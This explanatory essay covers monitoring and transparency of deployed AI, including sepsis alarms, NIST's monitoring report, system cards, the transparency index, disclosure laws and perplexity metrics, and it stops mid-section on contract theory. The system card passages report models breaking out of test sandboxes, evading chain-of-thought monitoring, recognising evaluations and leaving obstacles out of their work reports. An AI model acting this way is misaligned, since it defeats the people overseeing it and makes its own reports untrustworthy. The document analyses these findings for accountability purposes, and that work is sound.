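# Monitoring AI systems through their performance, and what transparency adds

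## What does it mean to monitor an AI system, and to call one transparent?

Monitoring an AI system means repeatedly measuring how it behaves while people are using it. For example, a bank might count how often its fraud detector blocks honest customers, and a software company might log crashes and complaints about its chatbot. Transparency means that a stated audience can get information about the system and how it was made, beyond its behaviour, in a form they can use and check. This information might include which data went into the system, why it gave a particular answer, or what its makers knew when they released it.

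Monitoring and transparency both matter because of how developers build most current AI. They train a neural network, a large mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, instead of writing out rules line by line. Training changes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may work very well, but nobody wrote down what it responds to, and an engineer usually cannot tell by reading the numbers. People who must judge such a system therefore rely heavily on its observable behavior.

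### Models, systems and the people around them

The model is the trained network, and people use a system built on it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed regulations, standards and policy documents, and found that most of them distinguish the two poorly or not at all. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the adjustable numbers) and an architecture (the way the parameters connect), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act similarly treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. The European Commission notes that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, usually has some form of interface, so it will normally count as a system.

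The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who is held responsible for a failure. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because a model that passed all its tests can still misbehave inside a product that gives it different instructions, filters or tools.

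Several parties have a stake in such a product. The developer trains the model, builds the system, or does both. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital, uses the system. An auditor examines it from outside, and a regulator sets and enforces the rules. The affected person lives with the result, often without having chosen the system or knowing it exists.

### A hospital alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. Many hospitals therefore run software that reads patients' records and raises an alarm when someone looks likely to have it. Staff can see the alarms and later learn which patients had sepsis, so they can calculate a catch rate (the share of septic patients that the software flagged) and a false alarm rate (the share of other patients that it flagged). *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues,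 2023) describes an experimental model that, at its more sensitive setting, caught 79% of sepsis cases on average across four hospitals and raised a false alarm for 33% of the other patients.

The staff cannot see what the software has learned to respond to. Doctors tend to order a blood test for lactate when they are already worried about a patient. In the records that Prasad and colleagues used for training, 51% of the patients without sepsis had never had the test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. So a model could do well on past records by detecting whether a doctor had ordered the test, whatever the result. Prasad and colleagues point to a published algorithm whose developers filled in every missing value with –9,999 because this improved its performance. Its accuracy was 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

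When doctors don't suspect that a patient has sepsis, they don't order the test, so the software returns a low score, which reassures them. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". They present it as a theoretical risk and do not show that it has harmed anyone, but they cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which accounted for the fact that doctors choose whom to test.

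A performance signal is anything observable about how well a system does its work, such as the alarms, the catch rate and the false alarm rate in this case. An internal property is a fact about the system that its outputs do not show directly, such as whether the model responds to illness or to doctors' suspicion, what a system has learned to aim at, or whether it would behave the same when unobserved. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure. For instance, people often use a high accuracy score on past records as a proxy for the software's ability to recognise sepsis.

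Researchers can assess the internal property indirectly by checking how well the software performs before doctors have acted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that one product's accuracy dropped only slightly in such a check. The check still relies on a proxy, because "had sepsis" in practice means "met a written set of criteria for sepsis", and several sets are in use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding predictions made after the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the score slightly under one definition and not at all under two others.

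### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

An evaluation is a planned test of a system, usually before release. The developer normally runs it, sometimes with outside help, to learn what the system can do and how it fails under conditions the tester has chosen. Monitoring begins after release and continues for as long as the system is in use. The deploying organisation or the developer usually does it, to learn whether the system still works on the people and inputs it is used on. An audit is a narrower examination, before or after release, in which a party other than the developer checks whether the developer's stated claims are true or whether the system meets a stated standard.

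In practice, the boundary between monitoring and auditing is loose. Some organisations call a review of their own work an audit, and a participant at a government workshop in 2025 asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The hospital example makes the difference fairly clear. Hospital staff may notice that the alarm has caught fewer cases since March, but they have no particular reason to compare that figure with the vendor's sales brochure, and may have good reasons not to publish it. An auditor comes to compare the alarm's performance with the brochure's claims. But an auditor who comes once a year depends on whatever records the hospital kept in between.

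### What the US standards institute found

That workshop was one of three behind the most systematic account of the field so far, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", made once a system is in at least partial operation. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out wider matters such as economic trends. According to the report, tests before release are not enough, mainly because laboratory conditions leave out most of what happens in real use and because many AI systems can give different outputs to the same input.

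They sort monitoring into six categories. The hospital questions in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What it covers | A question about the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Does it still catch as many cases as last year? |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Do scores reach every ward on time? |
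| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of what they get from it | Do nurses understand the alarms, or click them away? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Could an intruder alter the records that it reads? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does its use of patient data meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects downstream, including on "human flourishing" | Do some groups of patients fare worse wherever hospitals use it? |

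The last category is hard to reconcile with the limited scope, because nobody can measure wide effects by looking at one system and its immediate surroundings. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should collect and connect information on where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and impacts follow.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and a literature review. NIST held the workshops in April and May 2025, one each for 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the publication elsewhere gives the total as over 250.) The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The workshop participants talked relatively more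 about human factors, while the papers dealt more with security. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together.

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor. They did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what an organisation should do after spotting an anomaly. NIST called AI monitoring "vast and fragmented" in *New Report*, its notice announcing the publication on March 9, 2026. This is evidence about what practitioners lacked, or thought they lacked, as of mid-2025. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring methods, so their work cannot show which ones perform well.

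One of the gaps they list is a "lack of direct visibility into model properties", which is a general form of the hospital's difficulty. Information about the system's surroundings is also incomplete. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and a deploying organisation may not know what went into the product it bought. The usual proposed remedy is more transparency, but the vocabulary for transparency is no more settled than the vocabulary for monitoring.

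### Four meanings of "transparent"

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, complained that "transparency" has too many meanings to express a precise policy aim, so policymakers make vague demands and engineers build things that may not meet them. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, also says the term has several meanings.

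A recent survey complicates the complaint a little. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers, and found that all three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy. They differed over whether they were getting it. 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers said that current practice reflected their needs very well, but only 28% of users did. The sample came from an online research platform and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not generalize. People can also agree on what transparency is for while disagreeing about what a company has to reveal. Distinguishing four senses of the word makes that disagreement easier to see.

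A system may be transparent in the sense that its developer has documented what it is for, what data went into it, how it did on tests and where it fails. Mostly professionals can use this documentation, such as a hospital's purchasing team or a regulator. The usual formats are the model card, a short factual sheet about a model, and the longer system cards that large developers publish with new releases. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* describes an international standard for the vocabulary. Documentation can be thorough and still leave out the reasons for any particular output. None of the model cards that *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined contained any information on explainability, so a hospital that bought one of those models could not use the card to tell a patient why the alarm had missed her.

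She wants individual decisions to be explainable, so that she or her doctor can learn which facts about her produced the score. OECD policy similarly holds that people harmed by an output should have enough information to challenge it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a similar legal case for disclosing the proxies behind a decision, since a person cannot contest an error without knowing its basis. Some systems make this easy. The simplest model in Prasad and colleagues' study uses nine facts available for nearly every patient on arrival, including age, temperature and oxygen level, and gives each a fixed weight, so a nurse could say how much each one had contributed. If a company sold such a formula but kept its training records secret, every score would be explainable, but outsiders could not check which patients the weights came from. The model's simplicity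 also reduced its accuracy, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across the four hospitals. Explanations can also mislead people. Smith and colleagues cite research in which data scientists came to over-trust the charts that popular explanation tools produced.

A system is open to inspection when outsiders can examine its weights, internal activity, training data or development records (inside access), whereas an ordinary customer can only send inputs and read outputs (output-only access). This openness is useful mainly to auditors and researchers, who need skill and computing power to take advantage of it. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, provide much of this access, but they are no easier to explain, because researchers cannot learn why a model gave a certain answer just by having its weights. This kind of openness also does not always help monitoring. Once copies are running on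 other people's machines, the developer can no longer observe them, and a participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Finally, a developer can be open about its own conduct, including how it gathered its data, which incidents it knows of, what it did about complaints, and who decided that a product was ready. Regulators, journalists and the public can use this information without technical training, but companies have obvious reasons to withhold it. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that developers publish little about how they respond when customers break their usage policies. A developer can also disclose more about its conduct without opening its model to inspection. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training, and the service returned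 after OpenAI added disclosures. Italians then knew more about what the company did with their data, but they still could not look inside the model. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded there.

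## What do developers disclose about their systems?

The documents that AI developers publish with their products go back to two proposals. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone who assembles data for machine learning should record why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses it suits. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even cheap components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gave the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups, so a buyer could see, for example, whether a smile detector made more mistakes on older men than on young women.

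Both proposals suited models built for a single task. A large language model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer usually adds filters and instructions before releasing it. OpenAI therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the model together with its safeguards. Its card for GPT-4, in March 2023, described at length how the model might help someone do harm and what OpenAI had done to prevent it. But OpenAI left the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it out of the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. System cards have generally continued to include far more about a model's dangerous abilities than about how its developer made it.

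### One card from November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share an underlying model and a system card. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and organisations must apply to use it.

Readers can check some of what Anthropic published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organisations tested the model before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR had also published its own report on Anthropic a few days earlier, so readers could compare its findings with the company's.

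In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not be confident in its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 did not cross one of its thresholds for speeding up AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because METR's figure was for a newer internal model, although he considers that model close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Without METR's report, he would have had no outside figure to support his argument.

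Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. An organisation with access to Mythos could test it on published flaws to see whether that figure seems plausible. It would still need to know whether the training data included descriptions of those flaws, because a model trained on a description might be repeating it rather than finding the flaw.

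Readers have to take other results on trust. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without getting out. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if the scenarios resemble real use, but Anthropic designed them, ran them and counted the results. The company also cites a security firm, which it doesn't name, that found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos discovered were missed by every other leading model the firm tried.

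Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the version before 5.2 explains two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. For version 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for another recent Claude model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

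Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how high a number would have changed it. This gap is more serious than a missing statistic, because readers who have the test results and the verdict but not the rule connecting them can't tell whether Anthropic applied the same standard to this model as to the last one.

System cards contain some findings that embarrass the companies that publish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections on training, internal use, biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards, along with a change log. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its main findings. OpenAI reported that the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The chain of thought is the reasoning that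 a model writes out before it answers, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than the earlier one to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. However, OpenAI decided which tests to run and which results to include.

Developers disclose much less about their training data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, names three broad sources: public information on the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Readers can't tell from this whether a particular book, website or test was in the data.

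### Scoring the companies

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities compare developers through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other people build products.) The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which describes the third edition, says each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer. One indicator in the earlier editions, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid to people who prepared its data.

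The indicators fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing power and energy. "Model" covers the model's properties, abilities and risks, and the tests its developer has run. "Downstream" covers how the company distributes the model, what customers may do with it, and what effects follow. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream indicators, 12 of them on how the company acquired its data.

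To score the companies, the team first asks each one to submit a report on its main model. For the 2025 edition, it contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven that submitted reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The team compiled reports for the other six from public information. AI agents helped with the search, and a person reviewed everything they found. Companies can respond to the team, clarify their practices and publish more to improve their scores.

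A point therefore means only that a company has disclosed something, whether or not its practices are good. A developer that paid its data workers badly could satisfy the wages indicator by publishing what it pays them.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
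| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team compiled six | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The top group's customers may explain its high scores. They are mainly businesses, which have a reason to ask how a model was made before putting it into their products, and some power to insist on an answer. Wan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking and have little incentive to earn a high one.

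Developers that released their models' weights did not reliably score high. Among those that did so, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone can download a model from the second group, but they won't learn much about the data or labour used to produce it.

Companies were least open about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. They were more open about tests, but often left out details that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This makes the published scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on the test questions may score well only because it memorized them. Readers of a system card usually can't tell how much of a score is due to memorization.

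### Did transparency fall in 2025?

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. The averages are consistent with that, but they don't measure the same thing each year.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the team gave credit only for information it could find in public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports and then published them, and the average company revealed new information on 16.6 indicators. The gain was real because this information became public, but it shows what companies will disclose when researchers ask them directly, not that they had become more open on their own initiative.

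Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote many of its indicators and made several of them stricter, so a company could have published the same information as in 2024 and lost points. The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were scored for the first time, and two of them came last.

New entrants can't explain the whole fall, however. Six companies that had also taken part in 2024 lost points, from 2 for Amazon and 5 for Anthropic to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Mistral's score may have dropped partly because the team had to compile its report in 2025, whereas all 14 companies scored in 2024 had submitted their own. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

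The best evidence of a real decline in openness comes from individual disclosures. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a difference that a change in scoring could not have produced. Wan and colleagues found other cases of companies withdrawing information they had once provided. Some companies therefore did become less open, though the size of the average decline is unclear.

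The index also goes out of date quickly. The latest edition Stanford lists, from December 2025, scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google on Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since replaced those models, and their disclosures may have changed too.

### What the law requires

Companies made most of these disclosures voluntarily, but the European Union, California and New York have begun to require disclosure. Their rules differ mainly in who receives the information. The EU dates below reflect the amendments that came into force in July 2026.

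| Rule | What companies must disclose | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system, including its purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs | Organisations that deploy it | December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That a person is dealing with an AI, or that certain content is artificial | People who use the system or see the content | August 2, 2026, with a short grace period for marking the output of older systems |
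| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation for a general-purpose model, information for companies that build on it, and a summary of its training content | Authorities on request; the companies building on it; the public, for the summary | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and summaries of risks from the developer's internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services, for the internal risks | January 1, 2026 |
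| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports broadly like California's, plus registration details | The public; a state oversight office, for the registration | January 1, 2027 |

Article 13 is the rule that would matter most to a hospital buying a sepsis alarm. The vendor would have to tell the hospital how accurate the software is, how the vendor measured this, and when it might fail, including for particular groups of patients where appropriate. Article 13 would not require the vendor to tell patients. An alarm sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date, so the hospital may have to wait until August 2028 for this information.

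Article 50 gives patients and other members of the public much less information. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must generally disclose that it is artificial. Neither rule requires telling people how the system works or how often it is wrong.

Article 53 covers the models underneath such products. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with it, includes a form for documenting the model's size and structure, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy training took. Each entry shows who should receive it. Companies that build on the model get what they need to use it properly, while the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models,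 can request more detailed entries. The public gets only the training summary, which describes the main kinds of data and names the web domains that supplied the most material. This summary may help a newspaper find out whether the developer copied its site, but it usually won't show whether a particular test question was in the data.

California's law applies to developers of the models that require the most computation, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise those assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic named three outside testers, which is the kind of statement the law calls for. The law doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer can also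 comply by reporting that they played little or no part. New York follows the same approach, and both states also require developers to report serious incidents.

These laws would fill some of the gaps that the index identified. European regulators can now ask about computing power and data, which companies have been most secretive about, but the public would mostly gain information about safety plans, on which companies already published a good deal. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. That doesn't show the Code caused the difference, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

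### What disclosure costs

The reason developers most often give for withholding information is competition. If a company reveals how it selected its data or how much computing power it needed, a rival can skip expensive experiments. Developers also cite security, because details of a filter may help an attacker get around it. Another concern is misuse, since a full account of how a model helped biologists with a dangerous task could also help someone attempting that task.

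The competition argument is weaker than it looks as a general defense of secrecy. In the first edition of the index, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, although no single company satisfied more than 54. So other developers had published most of what any given developer kept secret. IBM's score is stronger evidence against the argument, but it doesn't settle the matter for the companies with the most advanced models, since IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose by describing its methods.

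The security and misuse arguments apply to particular details, which developers can usually protect by sharing them with fewer people. The EU's form separates what authorities may see from what customers receive. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, but they must describe in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Restricting access works only if someone with access to the full version has the time and skill to read it. The public sees only the redacted version and has to trust the company's reasons for the redactions.

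Developers have a different reason to keep test questions secret. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models and stop measuring anything useful. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI disclosed figures for how well its models predict text. Leading developers typically guard this measurement as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

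Most of a language model's training, known as pretraining, consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. To score it on a text of N tokens, OpenAI can take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, and calculate:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

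A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is customary, these scores mean that the models gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively, as a geometric mean. Models with seemingly small differences in score can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

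Outsiders can infer most about OpenAI's own progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.2 was far more capable in practice, so most of the improvement must have come from the stages of training after pretraining, including teaching models to reason at length before they answer. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again. Outsiders can see this acceleration in the figures, but not the reasons for it. Pachocki attributes the steep progress of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI automating the work.

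Comparisons between companies are harder, because a score depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 300. If the file is divided into 300 tokens, the score is 1.0. If it is divided into 250 longer tokens, the score is 1.2, even though the model predicted the file equally well. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the newer method produces fewer tokens, the later models look worse than they should, which would explain part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. Dividing the total error by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens would avoid the problem.

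Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it had access to OpenAI's test text and split it up the same way. It reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the score for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies can't do the same, because the text is a sample of OpenAI's private code. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

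Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity figures are a sensible start, but they aren't yet good enough to enforce a limit. They miss abilities that come from later training, and GPT-5.2 shows how large those abilities can be. A developer bound by such a limit would also have a motive to choose a text that kept its score within it, and outsiders couldn't recompute the score without the text and access to the model.

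The disclosure put pressure on other companies. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and quoted the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who argued that OpenAI's decision showed the figures were not very commercially sensitive. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI itself acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until December 14, when a new performance figure might have exposed it to claims from investors. Laws meant to protect investors from misleading statements can also delay information that would help the public judge a safety risk.

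### Seeing without knowing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing*, which first appeared in 2016, that even complete disclosure might not give people what they want from it. They questioned the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it and hold its makers to account. Several of the ten limits of transparency they described apply to the disclosures above.

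Disclosure can show people a problem without giving them the power to do anything about it. Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's judgement about AI research, but Anthropic didn't need his agreement to release the model. A company can also hide important facts by publishing a great deal around them. A long system card may contain the one finding that matters to a hospital, but the hospital's purchasing team has to find it and recognise what it means. Ananny and Crawford pointed out that systems also change, so a description that was accurate at release may soon be wrong.

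Ananny and Crawford's deepest objection is that people can see a component without understanding how the whole system behaves. For example, OpenAI's perplexity scores are precise, and Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as models reach a score of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know which abilities and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Even people with full access to these models can't say which abilities will appear. Ananny and Crawford concluded that accountability has to cover the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines, not just the inside of the machine.

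Defenders of disclosure can accept nearly all of this. Most people don't read company accounts, but they benefit when an analyst does and finds something wrong. Specialist readers such as METR and Mowshowitz play a similar role for AI. A published statement also commits the company that made it. If Anthropic publishes its rule for deciding whether a model is too dangerous, others can later point out if it breaks that rule, even if they don't understand the model. The missing biology threshold matters more than technical detail for holding the company to its commitments.

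This reply works well for questions about what a company did, but less well for questions about what a model will do. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Publishing more scores from the same tests would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

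## When can observed performance stand in for a property that cannot be observed?

A buyer who can't look inside a model has to infer its hidden properties from its results. A result is evidence of a property only if it is more likely when the property is present than when it is absent. If a faulty model would get the same good score as often as a sound one, the score is no evidence of whether the model is faulty.

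### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have some hidden fault. A test flags 60% of the faulty models (its catch rate) and 5% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate). Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Passed | 40 | 855 | 895 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. A flag raises it to 57%, so about 43% of flagged models are sound.

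The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of a fault after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if faulty ÷ chance of the result if sound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a pass it is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the odds of a fault from 1:9 to about 1:21. If faulty models passed 95% of the time, as sound ones do, the ratio would be 1 and the chance of a fault would stay at 10%. The sepsis software is close to this case because a high score on past records barely helps a hospital tell whether its model responds to illness or to doctors' suspicion. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would also push the ratio towards 1.

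The share of models that have the fault matters as much as the test. If half of all models had it, a model that passed would still have a 30% chance of being faulty. If only 1% had it, the chance would be 0.4%. For a new kind of fault, nobody knows this share. A tester can still publish the test's catch rate and false alarm rate, and readers can apply their own estimate of how common the fault is. But the catch rate is also hard to obtain, because the tester needs models already known to be faulty. Hospital staff eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but someone testing for a hidden aim usually has to build models with such an aim on purpose and hope that they resemble the ones that arise by accident.

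More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model passes a second test with the same error rates, and a fault that escapes the first test is no more likely than any other to escape the second. The chance of a fault then drops from 4.5% to about 1.9%. If the second test misses exactly the same faults as the first, the same 40 faulty models pass again and the chance stays at 4.5%. A developer that reports thirty passed tests of much the same kind may therefore have given readers little more evidence than one test would.

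### When the hidden thing is a choice

The fault in that example is a fixed fact about a model, but buyers also can't see some of a developer's decisions, such as how many hours to spend looking for dangerous behaviour. The developer makes these decisions knowing how customers and regulators will judge the product. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a buyer, depends on an agent, such as a developer, whose actions the principal can't observe.

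*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the idea to organisations that adopt language models, with the model as the agent. The paper treats what the model has learned as a hidden characteristic, which an organisation can screen for with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) before it chooses a model. It treats what the model does afterwards as a hidden action, which the organisation needs to monitor. The paper sorts existing methods into these categories but doesn't test how well benchmarks screen models.

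Bengt Holmström gave the standard account of what to monitor in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model an agent chooses how hard to work, luck intervenes, and the principal sees only the outcome. If pay depends entirely on the outcome, the agent bears all the luck, and a cautious agent will want compensation for that. A fixed fee removes the risk, but also the reason to work hard. The best contract is a compromise between the two. When the agent has only two options, high effort and low effort, the compromise satisfies an equation that Holmström later set out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016):

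1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for outcome x, and u′ is how much the agent values a little more money at that level of pay. f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of the outcome under high and low effort. λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how strongly pay responds to results. So pay depends on the outcome only through a likelihood ratio, as the buyer's conclusion did in the test example. The agent earns more than the flat rate for outcomes that are more likely under high effort, and less for those more likely under low effort. Holmström found this surprising because the principal in the model already knows that the agent will work hard under such a contract, and so has nothing to infer from the outcome.

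Suppose that the principal could also observe a second signal, y. Holmström proved that y is worth adding to the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that x doesn't already carry. This is the informativeness principle. The signal is worthless when

f(x, y | effort) = g(x | effort) × h(y | x)

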